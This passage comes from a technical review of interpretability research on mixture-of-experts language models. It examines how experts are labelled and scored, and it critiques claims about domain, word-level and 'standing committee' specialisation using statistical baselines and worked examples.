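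Even a good score may depend little on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an older dense model. In 91.3% of the positive examples, the token on which the feature fired most strongly was in the centre of the excerpt. Answering "yes" whenever the central token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. Counting the marked tokens worked almost as well, at 0.969. The paper therefore recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the description next to every score.

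### Labels for dictionary atoms

Tang and colleagues named their dictionary atoms but did not test the names. They assigned tokens to atoms by the strengths in $R$, then gave GPT-4 each atom's tokens as a bare list of words and asked it to describe the pattern briefly. In the earlier thorium-234 example, atom 446 is labeled "mathematical calculation", and its two parts, atoms 94 and 1156, are labeled "numbers" and "symbols".

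The tokens fit these labels only loosely. Atom 446 covers "A rate", "If" and "then" as well as parts of the equation, and the passage states a problem without calculating anything. Atom 1156 includes "If" and "is", which are not symbols. Atom 94 includes the "34" from "thorium-234", although the published list for its parent, atom 446, does not. Another atom is labelled "Date, symbol, and mathematical calculation", which seems to describe several functions rather than one.

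A bare word list also omits the information that hard negatives are meant to test. If an atom's list includes "rate", GPT-4 cannot determine whether the atom covers decay rates, interest rates or every use of the word.

Tang and colleagues call the labels suggestive and acknowledge that they did not measure how accurate they are. They published the prompt and an interactive viewer so readers can check labels by hand. Lasy and colleagues came closest to measuring this accuracy when they used a prompt with the same wording as a baseline for naming single experts in gpt-oss-20b. Descriptions written from lists of frequent tokens had an average F1 of 0.35, and those written from frequent token pairs had 0.42, in a test where always answering "yes" gives 0.26. Atoms may be easier to name than experts, but these scores are a reason to be cautious about any label based on a word list.

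### How RouterInterp describes an expert

Lasy and colleagues' own method, RouterInterp, starts from the hidden state that determines an expert's selection. It breaks this hidden state into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that applies the idea behind dictionary learning to hidden states instead of routing weights:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

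Here $x$ is the hidden state and $z$ is a much longer list of numbers, called features. TopK keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the network adds up the directions of the active features to get $\hat{x}$, its reconstruction of $x$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as the names of electronic components.

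The autoencoders for OLMoE have 32,768 features per layer, of which 32 are active on each token. Those for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072, with about 64 or 128 active. This works out to 512 features per expert in an OLMoE layer and 4,096 in a gpt-oss-20b layer.

The team checked that the features predict routing before using them to write descriptions. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers trained on the features predicted each expert's selection with an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for token counts. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the features scored 0.74 and token counts scored 0.56, so the word alone predicts routing much better in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b. The method depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states least accurately, the features scored 0.44, while a classifier using the same number of raw hidden-state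 entries scored 0.56.

#### Choosing the features

To find the features that support an expert's selection, Lasy and colleagues first measure how close the expert is to the cut-off. Expert $i$ is selected if its score $s_i$ exceeds $\tau_i$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The difference is the routing margin:

$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

In the earlier four-expert example, the scores were 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, with $k = 2$. Expert 1's score must exceed 0.5, the second-highest score among the other experts, so its margin is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Expert 4's score must exceed 1.0, so its margin is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. If a feature adds 0.7 to expert 1's margin, removing the feature would lower the margin to −0.2, and expert 4 would run instead.

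Removing every feature in turn would take too much computation, so the team estimates the effect from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. Feature $f$, with strength $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, contributes approximately

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^\top \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

A feature could make a large contribution on tokens where the expert isn't selected anyway. The final score therefore subtracts the average positive contribution on those tokens from the average on tokens that do select the expert:

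$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ selected}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^+ \mid i \text{ not selected}\big]$$

where $c^+$ is $c$ with negative values set to zero. Each feature goes to at most one expert, with preference for the highest score, and every expert keeps its best 45.

The autoencoders use the hidden state from before the layer's attention step, but the router receives it afterwards, so the features lack anything that this step adds.

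#### Writing and scoring the description

For each of the 45 features, the team collects two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the expert is selected and one where it is not. The second set contains hard negatives, since they share the feature with the positives and often the same word. The team gives both sets to the explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, which merges similar patterns and writes one description that may list several unrelated uses.

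The test for each expert uses 15 passages in which at least one token is routed to that expert and 85 in which it never fires. The routed tokens are marked in the positive passages, and random tokens are marked in the negative ones. The number of marks follows the same distribution in both groups, so it doesn't reveal which passages are positive, a clue identified in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, rates the match between the name and each passage from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a prediction that the expert fires.

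| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from frequent token pairs | 0.42 | – |
| Description from passages with the highest routing weights | 0.42 | – |
| Description from passages with the largest expert output | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

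RouterInterp scores about 65% higher than the token list on gpt-oss-20b, but the token list scores only slightly higher than always answering "yes". The list predicts a match if any marked token is among the 100 most frequent, which probably happens in most passages. The descriptions written from token pairs or whole passages are a better comparison, and RouterInterp improves on them by 18%.

The descriptions are still imprecise in absolute terms. With the sparser autoencoder on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64. In a typical test, the scorer would find about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly accept about 11 of the 85 negative ones. Using 45 features per expert instead of 25 made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised the score by only 0.03.

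The negative passages are also easier than those given to the explainer. If an expert fired at random on 12.5% of tokens, it would be absent from only 1.4% of 32-token passages. Passages where it never fires are therefore likely to be a different kind of text, and the scorer may detect this difference without identifying which tokens activate the expert. The scores do not show whether the descriptions can distinguish two uses of the same word. Even when the number of marks is matched, those in positive passages may be closer together than randomly placed ones, because neighbouring tokens often share experts, and no baseline tests whether this helps the scorer.

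To check the scorer, the team had people label 150 examples from 25 experts. Two people agreed with each other on 81% of the examples, and people agreed with the scorer on 86%. Corrected for chance agreement (Cohen's kappa), the figures are 0.49 and 0.60. The scorer is about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about whether a passage fits a description.

### The superposed specialisation hypothesis

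Lasy and colleagues use RouterInterp to argue that an expert specialises in several narrow, largely unrelated features. They call this the superposed specialisation hypothesis. The domain specialisation hypothesis instead holds that each expert handles one coherent area, such as medicine. In their examples, one expert fires on both C++ preprocessor directives and spices, and another on both medical conditions and electronic components.

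Their main theoretical reason is that related features would interfere with each other because they are often active together. An expert can handle spices and preprocessor directives with the same parameters because a token almost never involves both. The other reason, discussed earlier, is load balancing over small batches, but it applies less clearly to OLMoE. The team reports training OLMoE on batches of 4 million tokens, which would cover many subjects if the load-balancing penalty used the whole batch.

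Such mixtures are possible because routers can give similar scores to tokens with very different hidden states, as *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* found.

The team's direct evidence is the topic count mentioned earlier. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 most predictive features fell into 11.3 of about 50 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for random features. In layer 15 of OLMoE, the most predictive features fell into 10.8. If each expert had a single domain, its features should all fall into one cluster.

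The figure of 16.6 is an upper estimate because it assumes clusters of equal size, and clusters of text are rarely equal. If 10 of the 50 clusters contained 80% of the features, 20 random features would occupy only 11.9 clusters, and the experts' features would be hardly more related than random ones. Shuffling the features among experts would give the correct baseline. The count also depends on the number of clusters, since with five clusters it could not exceed five. It does rule out a layer in which most experts keep to one of these 50 topics.

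An expert that responds to several topics may still perform a single function. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b has four listed uses: injuries, technical formatting, the ends of brand names, and electronic components. The injury tokens include fragments such as "bruis", "abras" and "haemat", and the electronics tokens include abbreviations. Many of the tokens across these uses could belong to one operation, handling uncommon words that the tokenizer has split or shortened. Punctuation in code would not fit this explanation, and nobody has tested the explanation for this expert. But even if the expert did perform one operation on all these tokens, a method that sorts features by subject would report several unrelated topics.

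### Short names in *The Expert Strikes Back*

Herbst and colleagues (ICML 2026) name experts by the operations they perform. They conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts", such as one that closes brackets in LaTeX, rather than subject specialists or simple token detectors.

#### Evidence from single neurons

Their argument begins with neurons, the individual numbers inside an expert's feed-forward network. For 58 concepts, such as "verb" or "inside a fraction", they trained classifiers limited to a few neurons. In the six mixture-of-experts models, a classifier using one neuron often did nearly as well as one using 64, while in the six dense models it usually did much worse. The advantage over dense models was largest in models that select a small share of their experts. OLMoE also did better than a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters.

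The comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. For each concept, the team kept the best result from the whole model, choosing from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in the dense OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, which the router had already partly sorted. Separately, finding one neuron that responds to verbs is little evidence about the other 1,023 neurons in an OLMoE expert, so the presence of neurons that each respond to one concept does not imply that the whole expert has one role.

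#### From passages to names

To name the experts, the team drew one 32-token passage from each document in the Pile, 2 million tokens in total. For each expert, they ranked the passages by its largest effect on the hidden state, measured as the length of its output multiplied by its routing weight, $g_i \lVert E_i(x)\rVert$. A high routing weight does not guarantee a large effect, because a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero.

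Gemini 3 Flash Preview was both explainer and scorer. As explainer, it received 20 of each expert's top 40 passages, together with the next tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and had to write one hypothesis of 3 to 12 words. The test used 10 of the remaining top passages and 10 passages on which other experts in the layer were active.

This gave names for about 1,100 experts, from eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most names had an F1 above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.67 for always answering "yes". The name for the LaTeX expert, number 17 in OLMoE's layer 15, had a perfect score. Another OLMoE expert specialises in the rules and character classes of role-playing games (F1 0.82), and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

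An expert's name can be wrong even when it scores well. Expert 60 in OLMoE's layer 9 was named for personal and place names from Asia and Africa, with an F1 of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues studied this expert more closely and concluded that it responds to sequences of letters, such as "iy" and "az", that are common in such names. One of its top passages is about GuruFocus.com, a financial website. Names that only sound Asian or African would be useful hard negatives here.

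When names failed, they were usually too narrow. Eleven of the explainer's 20 passages for expert 5 in layer 11 contained "i.e.", and the resulting name described predicting the second half of abbreviations. The expert also predicted "swers" after "An" and the colon after a drive letter. The name had a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.3. The team correctly treats this as an error by the explainer, but an expert with several unrelated uses would produce the same pattern.

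Some of the published names also cover several things. One expert in ERNIE's layer 4 is labelled "Scientific suffixes, Latin technical terms, and Wikipedia disambiguation links", which would fit the superposed specialisation hypothesis well. Herbst and colleagues claim only that short functional names describe experts well enough to be useful, not that experts are entirely monosemantic.

### What the two studies disagree about

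Herbst and colleagues write in their lay summary for ICML that their analysis "settles a long-running debate" about what experts do. Lasy and colleagues read their results as evidence that experts are highly polysemantic. Both teams studied OLMoE, but they measured different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

The tests differ greatly in their proportion of negatives, which partly explains the large gap between the F1 scores of "above 0.8" and 0.49. For example, a name that matches 8 of 10 positive passages and 2 of 10 negatives has an F1 of 0.8. At the same rates, it would match 12 of 15 positives and 17 of 85 negatives, and its F1 would drop to 0.55. Conversely, RouterInterp's average error rates on gpt-oss-20b would give an F1 of about 0.72 on a balanced test.

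The positive examples differ even more. Herbst and colleagues' 40 top passages are 0.06% of the 62,500 they sampled, while an average OLMoE expert fires on 12.5% of all tokens. If an expert responds strongly to role-playing games and more weakly to five other things, all 40 passages may be about games. The short name would then pass their test but fail to predict when the expert fires in ordinary text.

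Lasy and colleagues' rerun of this naming method supports this. On their own test, the short names scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE (the "largest expert output" figures in the table above). Nineteen percent of the OLMoE names were so narrow that they scored zero. The other 81% averaged about 0.38, better than always answering "yes" but well below RouterInterp's 0.60. The scorer in this test was also stricter, since it rejected matches based only on the word itself. The results show that a name of a few words rarely predicts when an expert is selected across ordinary text, which Herbst and colleagues' test could not have detected.

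The teams also count concepts differently. RouterInterp sorts the inputs that lead to an expert's selection, while Herbst and colleagues' explainer is also given the tokens that the expert's output promotes. The two methods can give different results. To compare inputs with outputs, Herbst and colleagues grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters and compared each expert's share of every cluster with the layer average. A score of 0 means that the expert matches the average, and 1 means that it has no overlap with it. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for the tokens it promoted. It receives almost any kind of token, so it would seem polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its outputs are those of a specialist that mainly promotes closing brackets and similar symbols.

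Herbst and colleagues also found that late-layer experts' outputs look far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and take this as evidence that the experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. Some of the increase is automatic, because splitting a cluster can only preserve or reveal differences from the average, so finer clusters tend to raise every expert's score. The size of the increase is still informative, because an expert that promoted all biology words in their usual proportions would see its score rise very little when the biology cluster was split.

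The two accounts are compatible for an expert like the LaTeX one, which performs a single operation on varied input, but they conflict for an expert whose outputs are as varied as its inputs. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts might group tokens that need similar processing, but leave the question to future work. Sorting each expert's 20 features by what the expert does to its tokens, instead of what the tokens are about, would show how many experts are of each kind.

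### Naming combinations of experts

Adding numbers to the earlier closing-bracket example shows how well two polysemantic experts can identify one feature together. Suppose 100,000 tokens include 2,000 each of closing brackets, spices, Spanish verbs, electronic components and dates. Expert A, in one layer, serves brackets, spices and Spanish verbs. Expert B, in another, serves brackets, components and dates. Each fires on 90% of the tokens it serves and on 5% of all others. Within each kind of token, whether one expert fires is independent of whether the other does.

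| | A fires | B fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| All other tokens | 8,300 | 8,300 | 585 |
| Share that are closing brackets | 18% | 18% | 73% |

Either expert alone is poor evidence of a bracket. A token that selects both is quite likely to be one, and 81% of all brackets select both. The gain from using the pair depends on how much the experts overlap in the other tokens they process. If B also processed spices, brackets and spices would be equally common among the tokens that select both, and separating them would require a third expert.

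To test whether real groups work this way, one could name a group from the tokens on which all its members fire, then compare how well this name and the members' own names predict when the whole group fires. The positives would be new tokens on which every member fires, and the hard negatives would be tokens on which only some do. The comparison would need to include a prediction that combines the members' names, answering "yes" only if all of them fit the token. If the group's name did no better than this combination, it would add no information to the members' names.

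Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Tang and colleagues did not score their atom labels, and Ye and colleagues used automated scoring only to discard uninterpretable clusters. Lasy and colleagues suggest that sets and paths of experts may be easier to interpret than single experts, but they scored only single experts. Their descriptions would also have to change before anyone could combine them in this way. RouterInterp assigns each feature to at most one expert, so a "closing bracket" feature that supports both A and B would appear in only one of the two descriptions, losing the overlap that makes the pair informative.

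## Whether expert groups follow tasks, words or a common core

An atom labelled "mathematical calculation" could fire throughout a set of physics problems for several reasons. It may support calculation wherever calculation occurs. It may respond to digits and equals signs, which are common in physics problems. Or it may fire on nearly all text, so that the label describes only the sample someone looked at. These readings make different predictions about new text:

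| What the group marks | Same word, different task or domain | Different word, same task or domain | Different word, different task or domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task or domain | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Particular words | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A common core | Fires | Fires | Fires |

In ordinary text, task groups are hard to tell apart from word groups because every subject has its own vocabulary. "Plaintiff" is much more common in law than in physics, so a group for that word would look like a group for law. A single layer can also have task groups, word groups and a common core. In each layer of OLMoE, the router selects eight experts for a digit in a physics problem, and some of them may respond to the digit, some to the calculation and some to almost any token.

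### Expert groups and domains

Tang and colleagues argue that expert groups follow domains. They used the 2,812 MMLU-Pro questions described earlier, which cover five domains, and measured the share of activity that falls in the most common domain, both for single experts and for groups. Groups had higher shares, so Tang and colleagues conclude that groups focus on particular domains more than single experts do.

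If five domains are equally common, a group that ignores the domain has an expected top share close to 20% only if it fires often. The expected share is higher for groups that fire rarely, because small samples are uneven and the top domain is whichever one happens to come out ahead. Suppose a group fires on five tokens, each equally likely to come from any of the five domains. There are 3,125 possible outcomes. In 120 of these the top domain supplies one token, in 2,100 it supplies two, in 800 three, in 100 four and in 5 all five. The average is 2.29 tokens, or 46%. The expected top share falls to about 28% with 50 tokens and about 22% with 500.

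An average expert in DeepSeek-MoE-16B fires on 9.4% of tokens, or about 57,000 of the 604,109 that Tang and colleagues used, so its baseline is practically 20%. A group of experts fires together on far fewer tokens, so groups would look purer than single experts even if neither had anything to do with domains. Repeats within one text can also mislead, as they can with pairs. A name that occurs ten times in a single law question could give its group a share of 100%. Tang and colleagues report no baseline for either effect.

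Groups can also be more domain-specific than their members simply because weak preferences multiply. Suppose each of six experts fires 1.2 times as often on mathematics as on any of the other four domains, and that the experts fire independently within each domain. Mathematics then accounts for 1.2 / 5.2 = 23% of each expert's tokens. For tokens on which all six fire, the factor is 1.2⁶ = 2.99, and the share rises to 2.99 / 6.99 = 43%.

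| How much more often each expert fires on mathematics | One expert | Three experts together | Six experts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 23% | 30% | 43% |
| 2 times | 33% | 67% | 94% |

Weak preferences like these are plausible. Lasy and colleagues found that single experts receive text from the Pile's subsets roughly in proportion to each subset's share of the whole collection. We could credit a combination of experts with a domain only if the group's share of text from that domain exceeded the share calculated from its members' separate preferences.

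Tang and colleagues also counted how often each expert fired in each domain and computed the cosine similarity between the domains' frequencies. Mathematics, physics and computer science were close to one another, while mathematics and law were further apart. The team takes this as evidence that collaboration between experts is specialised by domain, but the frequencies are those of single experts, not groups. As in the load-balancing example, two domains could use every expert at the same rate, and so have a similarity of 1, without having any pair of co-firing experts in common.

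The comparison also cannot separate the effect of domains from the effect of words. Mathematics, physics and computer science share digits, symbols and much of their vocabulary, so their frequencies would be similar even if routing depended on words alone. Repeating the comparison with only tokens that occur in all five domains, such as "the" and "if", would remove most of this effect. Tang and colleagues also tested the link to domains by pruning the experts associated with each domain, which gives stronger evidence than counting.

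### Word senses and substitutions

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran two tests to separate meaning from wording. They first changed the meaning of a word while keeping the word itself, then swapped the word within a fixed sentence. They studied six models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (about 670 billion parameters).

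The first test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, used in either the same sense or different senses. "Carry", for example, means one thing when people carry camping gear and another when sound carries over water. The second test used SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutions. In a sentence about a "glorious" show, substituting "splendid" keeps the meaning, while "notable" changes it. In both tests, the team asked the model to define the word in context and supplied the start of the answer, up to and including the word itself.

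They measured how many experts two inputs share and corrected for chance. If the inputs have $o$ of their $k$ selected experts in common, in a layer with $N$ experts, the score is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

A score of 0 means the overlap is what uniform random selection would give on average, and 1 means the sets are identical. In DeepSeek-R1, with k = 8 and 256 experts, two random selections share an average of 0.25 experts, so two inputs that share six experts score 0.74.

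In both tests, all six models had significantly higher overlap when the meaning stayed the same, so routing cannot depend on the token alone. The difference was greatest in the middle layers and tended to increase with model size, although Llama-4-Scout had a large difference for its size.

The differences are small, though, averaging a few hundredths. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.05 amounts to 0.4 of an expert out of eight. Even when a word is used in different senses, the experts chosen for it overlap far more than they would by chance. The prompt asks for a definition, which may exaggerate the effect of meaning. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to have similar subjects, so the first test does not fully separate sense from subject.

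The earlier "bank" example from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* suggests a much larger effect, but it uses only one pair of phrases and has no same-sense pair for comparison. Two phrases about river banks might also share few experts in that model. The few experts that the two uses of "bank" did share mostly handle function words, such as determiners, so they fit the common-core reading better than the task or word readings.

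### A model trained on separate tasks

Real text has no agreed list of tasks, so Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) constructed their own tasks in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*. Each task is one relation, such as which country a place is in, from WikiData5M, a large collection of facts. The sentences for each task are built from five templates and 200 pairs of names. The model has one layer and sends each token to a single expert.

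The team first proved that such a model can give every task its own expert. Attention separates the template from the name, the router uses only the template, and the chosen expert supplies the next word. An expert needs at most $L|T| + N$ neurons, where $L$ is the maximum template length, $|T|$ is the number of templates for the task, and $N$ is an upper limit on the number of facts. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

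In experiments with 20 tasks and seven experts, ordinary next-token training spread each task over several experts, and load balancing did not change this. A clear correspondence between tasks and experts appeared only when the team assigned an expert to each task in advance and added a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the routing probability of the assigned expert.

Accuracy in this setting was 89.6% with ordinary training, 90.1% with load balancing and 91.2% with the task loss. The task loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in 14 of the 16 settings with more than one expert, by at most 3.8 percentage points. Routing by task therefore did not hurt accuracy overall, but a model could do nearly as well without it.

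These results show that experts need not follow tasks even when the tasks are perfectly distinct. They provide little evidence about deep models, where later routers can use the results of earlier layers. The model also uses only one expert per token, so it cannot form groups. Even the clear routing under the task loss could depend on words, because phrases such as "is located in" identify the task.

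### The same token in different programs

Hayashi and colleagues' study of 851 C programs, described earlier, provides evidence that expert groups in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B follow words. They lined up pairs of programs and compared the experts selected at matching positions, separating positions where both programs had the same token from those where the tokens differed. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Uniform random selection gives about 0.016.

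| Pairs of programs with different compiled code | Layer 0 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same token | 0.709 | 0.485 | 0.437 | 0.483 |
| Different tokens | 0.101 | 0.223 | 0.194 | 0.175 |

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity matters most in the first layers and context in the middle ones. Different tokens do share more experts in layer 14 than in layer 0. But token identity still makes a large difference in layer 14, where the same token shares about 5.2 of its eight experts across programs (a similarity of 0.485), while different tokens share about 2.9.

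This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that, in the middle layers, the part of the hidden state the router uses contains almost no information about token identity. Differences between the two studies could explain much of this.

Matching tokens may use similar experts partly because their contexts are similar. Hayashi and colleagues' programs all answer the same request, so a repeated token usually also has the same role and similar surroundings. In 20 pairs of programs that branched from a common beginning, the similarity for matching tokens fell from 0.578 just after the branch to 0.294 after 200 steps, or from about 5.9 to 3.6 shared experts out of eight. This suggests that context matters, but the later figure is uncertain because only 2% of positions still had matching tokens by then.

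The studies also measured different things. Hayashi and colleagues measured how well a token predicts its experts, while Ye and colleagues measured how well the visible part of the hidden state predicts the token. Routing can depend heavily on words without carrying enough detail to identify each one. If every determiner went to the same eight experts, for example, you could predict the experts perfectly from the token "the", but you could not tell from the experts whether the token was "the", "a" or "this".

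Ye and colleagues' own clusters also suggest that some word information remains. Even the clusters based on the visible part repeated the same tokens far more often than random samples of text would.

Combining expert selections across layers could recover more information about the input than one layer provides. Hayashi and colleagues cite work by Nuriyev and Kulp that reconstructed input tokens from expert selections with 91.2% accuracy. This could be compatible with coarse routing in the middle layers, because many coarse choices together can identify a word, and early layers may identify it more directly.

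Uneven expert usage also complicates the comparison of different tokens. If expert $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, two unrelated tokens share $\sum_i p_i^2$ experts on average, or 0.25 under uniform selection. In layer 14, expert 132 fires on 67% of tokens, so it alone contributes 0.67² = 0.45, nearly twice the uniform total. Some of the 2.9 experts shared by different tokens are therefore shared only because they fire often, and the higher similarity in the middle layers could come from more uneven usage there rather than from context. Separating the two would require the selection rates of all 256 experts.

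### The case for a standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the same few experts handle much of the processing in every domain. They call these experts a standing committee and identify them with a method called CommitteeAudit. They applied it to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, grouped into nine domains such as physics, the humanities, and business and law.

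#### How CommitteeAudit selects experts

The method takes the routing weights at the last token of each question and averages them over a domain. The result is the expert contribution index of expert $i$ in domain $\tau$:

$$c_{i,\tau} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_\tau}\big[G_i(x)\big]$$

Here $D_\tau$ is the set of questions in the domain and $G_i(x)$ is the expert's routing weight. A separate step checks whether routing is more similar within a domain than across domains, and excludes domains where it isn't.

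CommitteeAudit then ranks the experts of each layer in every domain by this index, giving experts outside the top $k$ rank $k+1$. Candidates are experts in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, or at least eight of the nine. CommitteeAudit computes the mean and variance of each candidate's rank across domains. The committee is the set of Pareto-optimal candidates, those for which no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

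Suppose expert A has an average rank of 1.5 and a variance of 0.4, B has 2.5 and 0.1, and C has 3.0 and 0.6. A has the best average rank and B has the lowest variance, so both join the committee. C does not, because A is better on both measures. If A ranked first in every domain, its variance would be 0 and it would exclude B too. This happened in the first layer of OLMoE, where expert 49 is the only committee member.

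#### Overlap between domains

Wang and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity between the top $k$ experts of different domains and found a mean of about 0.87 in all three models. With k = 8, two domains therefore typically share more than seven of their top eight experts, compared with one expected by chance in OLMoE. Each model's lowest layer value ranged from 0.53 in Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.80 in OLMoE. The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight.

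To compare members with other experts, the team divided the average weight per member by the average weight per non-member. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts have 66.3% of the weight, so the ratio is

$$\frac{66.3/4}{33.7/60} = 29.5$$

This looks like extreme dominance, but it is almost exactly what we would expect from any four of six experts that always run together. If the same six experts ran on every question and shared the weight equally, four of them would have 66.7% and the ratio would be 30. Most of the other committees are also only slightly above this level:

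| Model and layer | Committee members | Measured share of weight | Share if the same k experts always ran with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

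The same applies to the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 if a single expert has all of it. If $k$ of $E$ experts share the weight equally, the coefficient is $1 - k/E$, or 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The measured averages were 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger, but the increase mostly reflects the smaller share of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B selects. Nearly the same $k$ experts ran on every question, and this result is therefore more important than any dominance by a few of them.

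The committees' small size is not informative either. The nine domains have $9k$ top-$k$ places in total, and each candidate must occupy at least eight of them, so a layer can have at most nine candidates if k = 8 and six if k = 6. If eight candidates had unrelated average ranks and variances, on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.7 of them would be Pareto-optimal. The real committees average 1.7 members in OLMoE, 2.3 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 2.5 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues point out that committees stay small when the number of experts doubles from 64 to 128, but their selection rule would produce this in any model.

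#### Changing k

The team also repeated the OLMoE analysis with other values of $k$ and measured what share of the committee members found at $k = 8$ remained. It was 39% at $k = 6$, 17% at $k = 4$, and below 30% at $k = 12$ and $k = 16$. They describe the committee as centred on $k = 8$ and able to partially reorganise under other settings.

A core is not very stable if it loses most of its members when the model selects six experts instead of eight. However, the selection rule may exaggerate the turnover, because changing $k$ also changes which experts can be candidates and the rank given to those outside the top $k$. An expert can keep nearly the same routing weight and still lose its place in the core to another with slightly less variance. The overlap between the full top-$k$ sets would be a better measure of stability.

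#### The last token

CommitteeAudit measures routing at the last token "unless otherwise specified". In multiple-choice tests, prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:". Wang and colleagues do not give their prompt, but if it ended this way, they compared the routing of the same punctuation mark, used in the same way, across nine domains. The high overlap would then support the idea that experts follow words just as well as the idea that they form a common core.

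Several of the results fit this explanation. The share of experts in use was as low as 12% in some OLMoE layers, 9% in some DeepSeek-V2-Lite layers and 6% in some Qwen3-30B-A3B layers. That is almost exactly what a single token selects (12.5%, 9.4% and 6.3%), so practically every question used the same set of experts in those layers. Over all the tokens of a text, however, Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE spreads web text fairly evenly over its experts, and under even usage a three-expert committee could not hold 44% of the weight.

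Wang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 C4 samples in ten languages, which they divided into four groups. These samples have no question format, and their last tokens should vary. The committees again had one to four experts, which received between 12% and 66% of the weight, so high concentration does not depend entirely on a shared prompt.

But they were mostly different committees. The team published members for 14 layers on both kinds of text. The committees match exactly in one layer, partly overlap in seven and have no member in common in six:

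| DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer | Committee on MMLU | Committee on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19, 46, 51 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 11 | 28, 43, 54 | 16 |
| 19 | 4, 14, 47, 61 | 4, 6, 22, 25 |
| 25 | 1, 44 | 5, 25, 39 |
| 26 | 36, 56 | 56 |

Only eight of the 32 places on the 14 MMLU committees went to experts that were also on the C4 committee for the same layer. Random committees of the same sizes would have about one in common, so some experts seem to be prominent on both kinds of text. But most of the committee changes with the text, which should not happen if a core serves nearly everything. As with changes in $k$, the selection rule may account for part of the difference.

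#### Busy experts or a coalition

Wang and colleagues call the committee a coalition and say their method captures co-activation, but it uses only each expert's average weight. Like a passage total, that average does not show whether two experts ever ran on the same token.

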